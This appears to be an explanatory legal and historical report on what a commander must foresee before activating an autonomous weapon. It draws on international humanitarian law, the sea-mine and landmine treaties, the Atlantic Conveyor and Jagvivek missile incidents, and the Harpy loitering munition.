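# What a commander must foresee and know before activating a weapon that selects its own targets

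## What happens between activation and strike, and which rules apply

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Suppose a commander activates one at two in the afternoon to find and strike enemy military trucks along a supply road. The weapon is a loitering munition, which flies over an area searching for a target and destroys itself in the strike. When it is activated, the only trucks on the road belong to the enemy army. Twenty minutes later, a farmer's truck of the same shape drives in with a family in the back. The sensor registers the shape, the software finds a match, and the weapon dives. The commander chose a kind of target, an area and a length of time, but never saw the farmer's truck or chose to strike it.

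Weapons like this are already in service. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes the law of war and the protection of people affected by war. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, lists mines, some loitering munitions and the automatic guns that defend against incoming missiles. Armed forces have mostly used such weapons, apart from mines, against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with an operator who can step in. They are now becoming interested in using them against more kinds of target and in more kinds of place, which makes cases like the farmer's truck more likely.

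International humanitarian law (also called the law of armed conflict or the law of war) places its duties on people. A commander who activates the weapon at 2:00 therefore has to judge then what might be on the road at 2:20.

### From planning to strike

Planning comes first, and some of it happens long before the day of the attack. Officers decide which category of object the weapon may strike. Engineers then express that category as a target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that triggers a strike. A profile can use heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals. People also decide in advance how closely a reading must fit the profile before the weapon treats the object as a target, and which object takes priority if the weapon finds several (Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Someone also sets the search area, the active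 period and the number of weapons.

Activation is the moment after which the weapon needs no further human act to select and strike a target. The weapon may start searching later. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac 2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, mentions weapons that are activated well outside the operating area and begin to search only when they reach it.

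During the search, the sensors sweep the area and the software picks out candidates and compares them with the profile. A truck's legal status depends on whether it is serving the enemy's army, but the sensors can only measure features such as its outline and engine heat. Sari calls these proxy features, and the reliability of the match depends on how well they indicate legal status. A hostile radar's signal is a good proxy because emitting that signal is what makes the object a hostile radar. A truck's outline is a poor proxy because armies and farmers buy similar trucks.

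If the fit is close enough, the weapon applies force to the target it has selected, which is called the engagement, or strike. The interval runs from activation to engagement, or to the end of the active period if the weapon never strikes.

Under NATO's procedure for planned attacks, which Sari sets out in detail, staff research a candidate target, check the quality of the intelligence, validate the target as lawful and send it to the commander for approval. Immediately before the attack, the crew must still confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list. With the weapon on the supply road, people do the earlier work for military trucks as a category, and the weapon, rather than the crew, confirms that a particular vehicle belongs to that category.

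At two o'clock, the commander knows the target profile, the area, the period and the number of munitions, but does not yet know which object the weapon will strike, exactly where, or at what minute. If there are several munitions, or one that can attack repeatedly, the commander also does not know how many strikes there will be.

The share of a weapon's matches that are civilian depends on the traffic it sees as well as on the error rates measured in testing. In an invented example, a weapon matches 95 per cent of the military trucks it sees and wrongly matches 2 per cent of the civilian ones. If 5 military and 200 civilian trucks pass, it will produce on average 4.75 correct matches and 4 wrong ones, so nearly half of its matches are civilian. With the same error rates, if 5 of each pass, only about 2 per cent of its matches are civilian. A commander therefore needs to know the traffic and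 must also be given the error rates.

### What can change in the interval

The obvious change between activation and strike is that people and vehicles move, and the longer the interval, the farther they can go. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres in twenty minutes, so the commander has to consider every village within that distance by road. In two hours the truck covers 120 kilometres. In open country with roads in all directions, the area from which a truck could arrive grows with the square of the time, so an interval six times as long makes the area thirty-six times as large.

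An object's use can change while the object stays where it is. A tank, a warship or a military radar is a military objective by nature, whatever its current use. Most other objects qualify only temporarily. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target during the trip and a civilian object again afterwards, although its shape doesn't change.

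People change status even faster. Soldiers who surrender, or who are defenceless because of wounds or sickness, are *hors de combat* (out of the fight), and nobody may attack them. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender can look much like one about to raise it to fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium read it as surrender. The same problem arises with a weapon that targets trucks when a crew stops and climbs out with raised hands.

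The weapon's own performance can also change. Bad weather, failing light or jamming may degrade what the sensor registers. The enemy may hack the weapon or deceive it with false signals (spoofing). The weapon may also interact with other weapons in ways nobody planned. The ICRC concludes that these hazards make such weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, which is a reason to treat test-range results with caution.

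The military purpose may also lapse. The British military manual, which Sari cites, gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation deploys elsewhere. Similarly, a weapon that keeps searching an abandoned supply road offers its user little benefit but still endangers anyone who returns to the road.

Some of these events are easier to foresee than others. Anyone who asks can learn when market traffic uses the road. A commander can predict that some crews will surrender, but not exactly when. Someone who knows what the sensor measures can also work out much of what an enemy could do to fool it.

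### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The rules that apply to the farmer's truck are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The rule of distinction allows the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Article 52 protects civilian objects and defines a military objective by two tests. The object must contribute effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". For the farmer's truck, those are the circumstances at twenty past two, when perhaps nobody is watching.

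Under the treaty, in case of doubt, a person is presumed to be a civilian, and an object normally used for civilian purposes is presumed not to be serving the military. Software represents doubt as a match score. Sari argues that a machine can apply the presumption by holding fire whenever the score is below a set threshold, provided that a reasonable commander would accept that threshold.

Article 51 also bans indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective and attacks using means that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The ICRC applies this ban to a case much like the supply road, in which a commander activates a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. It also considers an attack indiscriminate if the commander does not know what else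 could trigger a strike, so on its reading a commander can be in breach even if no farmer ever drives by.

Proportionality is the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. It appears in Articles 51 and 57, and it applies even when the target is lawful. Attacking an enemy truck may be proportionate on an empty road but disproportionate beside a crowded bus stop. The commander must compare harm and advantage before activating the weapon, with no formula for converting one into the other, and both can change before the strike. Expected harm depends on where the truck will be when the weapon finds it, and it includes foreseeable indirect harm, such as the loss of a water supply. The advantage must be concrete and direct, and it changes with the wider battle, so destroying identical trucks on two different days may bring very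 different advantages.

Article 57 sets out the precautions required in attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that reduce civilian harm, and refrain from any attack they expect to be disproportionate. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack. They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

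Each of these duties becomes harder once the weapon is operating on its own. To cancel an attack, someone must be able to notice the farmer's truck and have a working link to the weapon. Sari divides verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the object is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object under attack is the one that was assessed. At two o'clock the commander can decide whether military trucks as a category are military objectives, but there is no particular truck yet to confirm. Whether the commander can still complete verification at that point depends partly on when an attack begins, which lawyers dispute.

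### What "feasible" means, and the reasonable commander

In Article 57, "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances of the moment, both humanitarian and military. The drafters chose the word over an earlier, stricter proposal that would have obliged attackers to "ensure" that they had properly identified their targets. At the diplomatic conference, as Sari recounts, Britain called that an unrealistic absolute duty, and Belgium distinguished an obligation to use certain means, which is what the final treaty imposes, from an obligation to achieve a certain result.

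According to military manuals, whether a precaution is feasible depends partly on the risk to troops in collecting more information, the other demands on scarce reconnaissance, and the quality of what the commander already knows. Watching the supply road is feasible if a surveillance drone is free, but perhaps not if the only drone is looking for artillery that is shelling the commander's own troops. The same test applies to the choice of weapon. The ICRC maintains that a commander cannot excuse a missing precaution on the grounds that the autonomous weapon made it impossible, if another weapon would have allowed it and was a feasible choice.

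The test for these judgments is what a "reasonable commander" would have concluded, that is, a competent commander with the information reasonably available at the time. War-crimes trials have done much to shape this test. It excludes hindsight, so the death of the farmer's family does not by itself prove a violation, but it does not excuse a commander who neglected to look for information. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that commanders decide on the basis of information from all sources reasonably available to them. That seems to include information about the weapon itself, such as a test report on how often it confuses trucks.

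States differ on how sure the commander must be that a target is lawful. Britain's manual protects a possible civilian only when there is "substantial doubt" about the person's status. Norway asks whether the person or object is more likely than not a lawful target, and France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty. The United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than speculation. An officer looking through binoculars can apply one of these phrases directly, but before an autonomous weapon is activated, somebody has to turn the phrase into a number, the match score at which the weapon strikes.

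### Which states the rules bind

According to Wikipedia's article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. Several of these states have large or heavily used armed forces, so the treaty alone would leave much military activity uncovered.

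Customary law fills most of it. Custom consists of rules that states follow in practice and accept as binding, and it holds for a state whether or not that state has joined the treaty. The ICRC counts 161 customary rules of warfare that bind all belligerents. Many of them, including those on targeting, also apply in civil wars, whereas Additional Protocol I covers international conflicts. The main rules exist in both forms:

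| Rule | Additional Protocol I | Customary rule, in the ICRC's numbering | Open question on the supply road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Articles 48, 51, 52 | 1 and 7 | Whose truck will match the profile? |
| No indiscriminate attacks | Article 51(4) | 11 to 13 | What else can trigger a strike? |
| Proportionality | Articles 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14 | Who will be near the truck? |
| Verification of targets | Article 57(2)(a)(i) | 16 | Who or what checks this particular truck? |
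| Choice of means and methods | Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | 17 | Would another weapon be safer for civilians? |
| Cancelling or suspending | Article 57(2)(b) | 19 | Can anyone still stop the weapon? |

The United States has criticised the method behind the ICRC's list of rules but has not rejected every rule on it. In practice, the US position is closer to those rules than the ratification record suggests. The US Department of Defense's manual requires feasible precautions, and the first it lists is reviewing the accuracy and reliability of information about a target.

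The protocol's rules on attacks apply to naval and air operations only if those operations may affect civilians on land. For other naval and air operations, Article 57 refers to the law of sea and air warfare and requires "all reasonable precautions" against civilian losses.

### Which systems count as autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. Lundgren and Wood (2026) call this the standard view in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They find that the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and many scholars also hold it, but report that no definition yet has broad agreement. A United Nations expert group's 2026 wording is similar but covers only lethal systems. The standard view sets no minimum level of sophistication, so a purely mechanical device can qualify.

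The ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Sari excludes them because a mine merely reacts to whatever touches or approaches it, without comparing possible targets. The disagreement matters little for the problem of foresight, since whoever lays a mine also lets later events determine what it strikes.

A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon, even when its pilot is far away. The pilot watches a particular truck, decides to fire at it, and can usually see if a family climbs in. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish the two by what the user knows beforehand, since the user of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will attack, or when, or where.

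A missile that locks on to a target also falls outside the definition if a human chose that target, even if the seeker steers the missile for the last few kilometres. The same type of missile selects its own target if the user lets it attack any truck of a given class within an area. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael, recognises types of target, but a pilot normally assigns each bomb a specific one. Rafael says the customer's policy and rules of engagement determine whether the bomb may attack something else when it cannot find its assigned target.

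Software that only recommends targets applies no force. The American Project Maven picks out objects in video and satellite images, and Israel's Habsora, also known as the Gospel, cross-checks intelligence and suggests targets. A person makes at least one decision between such output and an attack. That decision may involve little scrutiny, and some delegations to the United Nations talks worry about people who simply approve whatever the machine proposes. But a person approving a strike on a particular building can examine that building, while the commander of the weapon on the supply road has only a category of target and a forecast to examine.

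How much of what may happen between activation and strike must a commander foresee before activating the weapon? What must the commander be taught about the weapon's capabilities, limitations and destructive potential to foresee that much?

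## Sea mines and anti-ship missiles: early limits and two wrong ships

More than a century ago, states wrote treaty limits on the interval between activation and strike for a weapon with no software, the automatic contact mine. It explodes when a hull strikes it, whether the hull belongs to a battleship or a ferry. Both navies laid such mines in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and mines that broke loose went on sinking merchant ships after the peace. Delegates at The Hague then agreed on the *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), usually called Hague Convention VIII. They acknowledged in its preamble that a ban was impossible at the time, so they restricted how navies could use the mines to keep peaceful shipping as safe as war allowed.

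### The rules of 1907

Article 1 forbids laying unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. It also forbids laying anchored contact mines that stay live after breaking loose from their moorings, and using torpedoes that stay live after missing their mark.

These rules reduce what the user has to foresee. Suppose a captain drops drifting mines in front of a pursuing squadron. In an hour, a mine on a 2-knot current drifts 2 nautical miles and a steamer at 12 knots covers 12, so the captain has to think about ships within about 14 nautical miles (26 kilometres). If the mine stayed live for a week, it could drift more than 300 nautical miles, and the captain could not sensibly predict which ships would meet it. An anchored mine may stay live for months, but it remains where the chart shows it. A torpedo becomes harmless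 if it misses its target, so the user does not have to foresee which ships are farther along its course.

Because anchored mines may last so long, Article 3 also requires belligerents to take every possible precaution for the security of peaceful shipping and to do their utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time. If they stop watching a minefield, they must tell ship owners and, through diplomats, other governments where the danger zone is. Article 4 places the same duties on neutral states that mine their own coasts. A notice does not make a mine less dangerous, so it helps only if a ship's master receives it, understands it and can steer another way.

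The convention has large gaps. Belligerents have to give the notice only as soon as military exigencies permit, so a navy that wants surprise can delay it while merchant ships sail in. The convention doesn't specify how long the "limited time" is. Article 2 forbids laying mines off an enemy's coasts and ports with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping, but a navy can avoid the ban by claiming any military object as well, such as keeping a single gunboat in harbour.

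The convention also covers only contact mines, not influence mines, which react to a passing ship's magnetic field, noise or water pressure. Article 7 limits it to wars in which every belligerent is a party to the convention. A legal study, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since its adoption, but that it still influenced the customary law on sea mines.

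### Thirty days and 120 days

On land, aircraft, rockets and artillery can scatter thousands of mines, and nobody can chart each one as a minelayer charts an anchored mine. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), known as Amended Protocol II, therefore sets numerical limits on how long these mines can stay active. The protocol is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts particular weapons. According to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), mines delivered from a distance must have both a self-destruct and a self-deactivation mechanism. The first blows the mine up after a set time. The second is a back-up that leaves the mine inert, typically because a battery runs down.

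Under the protocol's technical annex, at most 10 per cent of activated anti-personnel mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

If a commander has 10,000 such mines scattered over 10 square kilometres, there are 1,000 live mines per square kilometre on the first day. Up to 1,000 mines may still be live at day 30, or 100 per square kilometre, and up to 10 at day 120, or one per square kilometre. If 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct, the back-up must disable 990 of them, or 99 per cent, so that no more than 10 still work at day 120.

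More than three-quarters of the exposure to live mines that the annex permits falls in the first 30 days, before its first deadline. All 10,000 mines may stay live throughout that period, which makes 300,000 mine-days (one live mine for one day). From day 30 to day 120, at most 1,000 mines may remain, which adds at most 90,000 mine-days. In the first 30 days, the self-destruct timer gives civilians no protection, so the commander has to rely on warnings, on the choice of place, or on keeping people out.

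Under the protocol, mines that soldiers lay by hand must either meet the same numerical limits on how long they stay live or lie in a marked area that troops monitor, with a fence or similar barrier to keep civilians out.

Figures like these help a commander decide when farmers may return to a field. "Up to 100 per square kilometre" is far more useful for that than an assurance that the mines switch themselves off. But the figures are standards for design and construction, and a bad batch or years in a hot depot could raise the real failure rate. They also don't determine whom a mine strikes, so a mine that meets the standard can still kill a child on the third day.

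### The ban on anti-personnel mines, and the states that left it

That is a large part of why most states later banned the weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) reports that anti-personnel mines kill and wound people indiscriminately. Uncleared mines also drive people from their homes, hinder aid and keep farmers off their land. They can remain for generations after a war. Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026) reports that at least 58 states and territories are still contaminated, some with devices from the two World Wars.

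The talks that produced Amended Protocol II needed every state to agree, and the heaviest users of mines would accept only modest limits. *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), from the newsletter Global Rift, recounts how Canada and a coalition of smaller powers and campaigners then bypassed those talks. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa. Its members may never use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and they must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. According to the newsletter, 94 countries have since destroyed more than 55 million mines. The United States, China and Russia never joined.

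The ban covers mines that the victim sets off. A soldier may still fire a similar charge by hand after seeing who is in front of it. The treaty thus distinguishes the two weapons by whether a person decides at the moment of the explosion. It does not cover sea mines or anti-vehicle mines.

In 2025, five members of the Mine Ban Treaty that border Russia or its ally Belarus filed to withdraw: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Withdrawal takes effect after six months, so the Baltic states had left by the end of December, and Poland was the last to leave, on 20 February 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The five governments cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine as their reason. Global Rift counted 162 remaining members in December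 2026.

Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty for the duration of the war, though it has not withdrawn. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), from the campaigners' research arm, calls the suspension unlawful under the treaty. UN News (2025) reported indications of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, including mines apparently dropped by drones. Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people worldwide in 2025, the most since 2020. At least 84 per cent of them were civilians, according to Global Rift.

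All five departing states are still parties to Amended Protocol II. If they scatter anti-personnel mines again, the 30-day and 120-day limits will apply, and their officers will have to make forecasts that they didn't need to make under the ban. The ICRC has since argued for time and area limits on autonomous weapons in general.

### How a radar-homing missile finds a ship

Unlike a mine, which waits for a ship to come to it, an anti-ship missile flies to where a ship is expected to be. The crew of an aircraft or warship picks a contact on radar, and the launch system loads the contact's expected position into the missile. For most of the flight, the missile steers by inertial guidance, working out its own position from its measured movements without sensing the target. Near the expected position, a small radar in the nose, called the seeker, switches on and sweeps the sea ahead. It locks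 on to an echo that fits its settings, and the missile steers towards that echo until it hits.

The strength of a ship's echo depends on its angle to the seeker as well as its size. A ship reflects much more side-on than end-on. Defenders exploit the seeker's reliance on echoes by releasing chaff, clouds of metallised strips that return a radar echo like a large ship's.

If the seeker locks on to a ship other than the one the crew chose, the missile has selected its own target, and the interval is its flight time. A missile that flies 110 kilometres at 240 metres per second takes 110,000 ÷ 240, or about 458 seconds, just over seven and a half minutes. A ship at 30 knots moves about 15.4 metres per second, so it travels about 7 kilometres in that time. Because it may turn in any direction, it could end up anywhere in a circle of that radius, which covers about 157 square kilometres. The 110-kilometre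 range is realistic for the American Harpoon missile. *Indian Air Force jet test fires Harpoon missile* (Tomkins, 2015) gives the Harpoon's range as more than 67 nautical miles, or 124 kilometres.

The seeker has to search because the target may have moved, but a search wide enough to find it can also find other ships. Suppose the seeker can detect anything within 10 kilometres of the expected position. A freighter at 15 knots moves about 3.5 kilometres during the missile's flight, so any freighter that starts within 13.5 kilometres could be inside the search area when the seeker switches on. To attack one ship, the crew should therefore know about all the shipping in about 575 square kilometres of sea. Halving the firing range halves the distance ships can move during the flight but does not change the search width. For a munition that searches for hours, ships' movement soon matters far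 more than the search width.

### The *Atlantic Conveyor*, May 1982

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War between Britain and Argentina, two Argentine Super Étendard jets attacked the British carrier group with French-built Exocet missiles. According to the Royal Navy (2021), the pilots hoped to hit a carrier, but the missiles locked on to the transport ship *Atlantic Conveyor*. The London Gazette (1982) lists the dead as three naval ratings and nine merchant officers and men, including the ship's master.

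*Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?* (Brooks, 2022) is the fullest reconstruction. Brooks served as an officer on the ship and worked from the official inquiry's report, ships' logs and witnesses' letters. Before take-off, the pilots received an estimate of the carriers' position, which analysts had derived from radar tracks of returning Harrier jets. They flew low with their radars off and climbed twice for a quick look. On the second climb they saw two large ships behind a smaller one. They chose the largest of the three, released both missiles from within 30 miles and turned away.

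The smaller ship was the frigate HMS *Ambuscade*. It and the carrier HMS *Hermes*, probably the ship the pilots had chosen, fired chaff to give the missiles false targets. Brooks thinks the missiles probably locked on to a chaff cloud briefly, flew through it, lost the lock and began a new search. *Hermes* and *Atlantic Conveyor* were ahead of them. *Hermes* was bow-on and so returned a weaker radar echo than *Atlantic Conveyor*, which was side-on. A lookout on *Hermes* saw a missile coming towards the carrier until it suddenly turned away to the right and hit the merchant ship.

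Other accounts agree on the main point. A defence minister told Parliament that the ships had fired chaff, and that the missiles had failed to acquire a warship and locked on to *Atlantic Conveyor* at the edge of their search area (Hansard, 1983). Two days after the attack, a petty officer on *Ambuscade* wrote home that the frigate's decoy rockets had diverted an Exocet, which then hit the merchant ship; Royal Museums Greenwich holds the letter. The accounts differ on the intended target. Admiral Woodward, who commanded the carrier group, thought the pilots had probably fired at *Ambuscade*, the first warship they met. Every account of what happened inside the seekers is an inference, since nobody recovered a record from the missiles.

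In this attack, the missiles hit a ship that was already close to the intended target at launch, and the pilots had probably seen it on their radar. The flight time mattered less, because the missiles covered about 10 miles a minute and flew for roughly three minutes, in which even a ship at 30 knots moves only a mile and a half.

They knew that several ships were sailing close together, and anyone familiar with the missile would expect chaff and know that a seeker can lock onto the wrong echo. They could not have predicted that *Atlantic Conveyor* in particular would turn its side at the critical moment. The law did not require them to predict this, provided that every ship the missiles might plausibly lock onto was a lawful target.

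*Atlantic Conveyor* was a lawful target, although the pilots had meant to hit a different ship. It was built as a merchant ship, but it was sailing with the main British force and carrying materials for a forward airstrip. Hansard (1982) lists three Chinook and six Wessex helicopters, ammunition and aircraft refuelling equipment among the cargo lost. The ship was contributing effectively to military action, and its destruction offered a definite advantage; the commander of the British land forces considered it the most serious loss of the war. The same shot would have been much harder to justify if a hospital ship or a neutral freighter had been nearby.

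The precautions that failed were mostly British. There had been no time to fit *Atlantic Conveyor* with chaff launchers. The agreed defence was to turn the ship's stern towards incoming missiles. They were approaching from a bearing of 310 degrees, so the ship, which was heading 170, needed to turn 40 degrees to port, to a heading of 130. According to Brooks, the order from *Hermes* was instead to turn to port to a heading of 040, which exposed the ship's side. Brooks suspects a slip in the signal by people who had about two minutes to act, which is a plausible guess. Woodward denied that he would ever have authorised turning the ship into danger.

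The Argentine pilots' choice of the largest ship no longer mattered once the missiles had lost it. A commander who knows only that the missile "homes on ships" cannot foresee this. Commanders should also be taught what it does after it loses its lock, because a missile that searches again may strike any large ship within reach. The 1907 rule requires a torpedo to become harmless when it misses, but no such rule covered the Exocets, which flew on through the chaff and found another ship. Five days later, Argentina fired its last air-launched Exocet at the same carriers. The Royal Naval Association's *30 May* reports that the seeker picked up the frigate HMS *Avenger* instead, chaff deceived it, and the missile fell into the sea.

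### The *Jagvivek*, December 1988

The second wrong ship was the *Jagvivek*, an Indian freighter bound for Singapore in peacetime. On 12 December 1988, an F/A-18 from the American carrier USS *Constellation* fired a Harpoon at an old hulk during an exercise north-west of the Hawaiian island of Kauai. The missile hit the freighter instead and killed a crewman. It was a practice round with no explosive in its warhead, but Deseret News' *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship killing 1* (1988) reported that it was 12 feet long and weighed about 1,000 pounds, and that the impact alone collapsed part of the ship's structure.

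The Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988) reports different accounts from the Navy and the ship's captain. The Navy said the *Jagvivek* was in a missile range of several thousand square miles that was closed to shipping. The Navy said it had issued a notice four days earlier and broadcast warnings over marine radio. The captain, P.M. Mirchandani, replied that the missile range had given the ship a course to steer and, 40 minutes before the missile struck, had told the crew they were clear of the area. A Navy spokesman promised an investigation of the captain's claim and everything else about the accident.

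Nobody disputed that the missile guided on the freighter instead of the hulk. The Navy stated that the crew had fired it close enough to the freighter's path for this to happen. The crew fired from beyond visual range of both ships, so the pilot could not have told them apart by eye. There was no enemy, chaff or jamming. The seeker worked as designed when it found a large metal ship near the target's expected position.

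The danger was foreseeable to anyone who knew how the missile searched and knew that the freighter was there. A thorough radar or air search of the area just before firing should have found the freighter. The newspaper gives the Harpoon a range of 65 miles and a speed of 684 miles an hour, so its flight would have lasted less than six minutes. In that time a freighter at 15 knots, a typical speed for such a ship, moves about 2.6 kilometres, so it cannot have come from far away after launch.

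Such a search was standard practice. A Navy spokesman said it would be "difficult to believe" that nobody had made one that day, but left the question to the inquiry. If the Navy's account is right, the notice and the broadcasts failed to keep the ship out, and the search was the remaining precaution. If the captain's account is right, the failure was worse, because the range staff had been talking to the ship less than an hour before. At 15 knots the *Jagvivek* would have covered about 18 kilometres since the all-clear, so either the all-clear was wrong or the people who gave it and the people who fired had different ideas of where the danger was. On both accounts, the ordinary remedy was to confirm where the freighter was and tell the jet's crew before they fired.

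## A radar-hunting munition that searches for hours

The Harpoon that struck the *Jagvivek* flew for less than six minutes, so the results of a good search of the area just before firing would still have been accurate when the missile arrived. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that hunts radars, can fly for hours, so what its user knew about the area at launch may be out of date by the time it strikes.

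### Why Israel built the Harpy

Crews who fire anti-aircraft missiles need radar to find and track aircraft, so an attacking air force tries to destroy or silence the radars early. Missiles that home in on a radar's signal can do this, but only while the radar is transmitting, so crews learned to switch their radars on only briefly. A munition already circling overhead when the radar comes on can attack at once.

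In the 1982 Lebanon war, Israel attacked air defences very successfully with radar-homing missiles and decoy drones. It developed the Harpy from that experience, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Germany, Britain and the United States began similar projects but cancelled them all, which left the export market to Israel. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users. For years the Harpy had almost no equivalents, and the American think tank CNAS (2014) knew of no other weapon then in use that searched a wide area and attacked what it found. Newer drones with image recognition have since appeared.

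Published figures for the Harpy's endurance differ. Watts and Bode give nine hours and a range of 200 kilometres. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, calculate at least 2.7 hours by dividing a range of 500 kilometres by a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour. Part of the difference comes from the version. Ynetnews' *The missile that looks like a UAV* reported in 2016 that the new Harpy NG could stay up for about nine hours, 40 per cent longer than its predecessor, which implies roughly six and a half hours for the older model. At the NG's average speed of 120 kilometres an hour, it would take an hour and forty minutes to reach a search area 200 kilometres away, leaving more than seven hours for searching. A commander who applied the 2.7-hour figure to an NG would think the danger had ended about six hours before it did.

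### From launch to dive

Before launch, the crew programs the Harpy with a search area and a library of signals from known air-defence radars. A rocket pushes the munition out of a canister on a truck, then its wings unfold and a small piston engine takes over. It flies to the search area, circles, and compares each radar signal it receives with the library. If a signal matches, the Harpy dives on its source, often from straight above, where most air-defence radars have a blind spot. This account comes from The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), which was written with the maker's help.

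If the radar switches off during the dive, the Harpy breaks off and goes back to circling. If an NG finds no sign of its main target, it attacks a secondary one or crashes in an area the crew chose beforehand. Because a Harpy cannot land and fly again, even a flight without a strike ends with 15 kilograms of explosive coming down somewhere. The commander has to know that the crash area will be empty hours after launch.

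The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls the weapon "fully autonomous and independent" in its sales brochure *HARPY* (2025). Elsewhere, IAI advertises that users can launch it "without prior intelligence on the target's location". This is why an air force facing mobile radars would buy it, but it also means the weapon works just as well for a commander who knows very little about the area.

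### A shell that searches for seconds

A sensor-fused artillery shell also finds its own target, but it is almost useless to someone who doesn't know where the enemy is. Janes' *New serial production of SMArt 155 slated for 2024* reports that the German SMArt 155 carries two submunitions up to 27.5 kilometres. Over the target area, each one descends by parachute and rotates so that its sensors sweep the ground in a spiral. When they detect a suitable vehicle, the warhead fires a slug of metal into the vehicle's roof.

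According to Diehl BGT Defence (2008), one of the companies behind the shell, each submunition starts searching 150 metres above the ground and covers about 35,000 square metres, a circle with a radius of about 106 metres. If it falls at an assumed 15 metres a second, it has ten seconds to search. If the shell's flight takes another 90 seconds, a truck at 60 kilometres an hour can travel about 1.7 kilometres between firing and the end of the search. Adding the search radius, the gunners need to know what is on the roads within about 1.8 kilometres of the aim point. A submunition that finds nothing destroys itself when its battery runs out. The manufacturer puts the dud rate below 1 per cent.

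Scharre and Horowitz point out that firing a comparable American weapon into a general area, without knowing of particular tanks there, would waste it. They make the same point about the HARM, an American missile that homes in on radars but stays in the air for only about four and a half minutes. Commanders using such weapons therefore have a military incentive to get fresh information about the target, which usually brings some knowledge of who else is nearby. The Harpy removes that incentive, so orders and training have to replace it.

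### What the commander knows at launch, and how it ages

At launch, the commander of a Harpy can know quite a lot about the radars it may encounter. Reconnaissance aircraft and listening posts record where enemy radars have transmitted and what their signals look like. Airports and weather services operate radars at fixed sites, which staff can plot on a map, and staff can compare the signals with the munition's library. They should also check harbours, because merchant ships carry radar, and the radars of their own side and its allies, because in some wars both sides operate the same models.

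The comparison has to use the library of the version they are about to launch. Ynetnews reported that engineers had extended the NG's frequency range downwards to detect more enemy radars. A wider range is likely to take in more civilian signals too, which makes it more important that the library can distinguish them from enemy radars.

Some of this information goes out of date faster than the rest. An airport radar will probably be in the same place next year, but a crew can pack up a mobile air-defence radar and drive it 20 kilometres in half an hour. People can enter or leave the area around it within minutes.

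Suppose an enemy crew sets up its radar beside a hospital an hour after launch. The signal still correctly matches that of a military objective, because a military radar is one by nature wherever it stands. But the strike may now be disproportionate, and a seeker that measures only radio signals cannot detect the hospital. The enemy's choice of site may be unlawful, but under Additional Protocol I the attacker still has duties towards the patients. The commander should have asked before launch which hospitals, schools and housing are in places where the enemy could plausibly put a radar.

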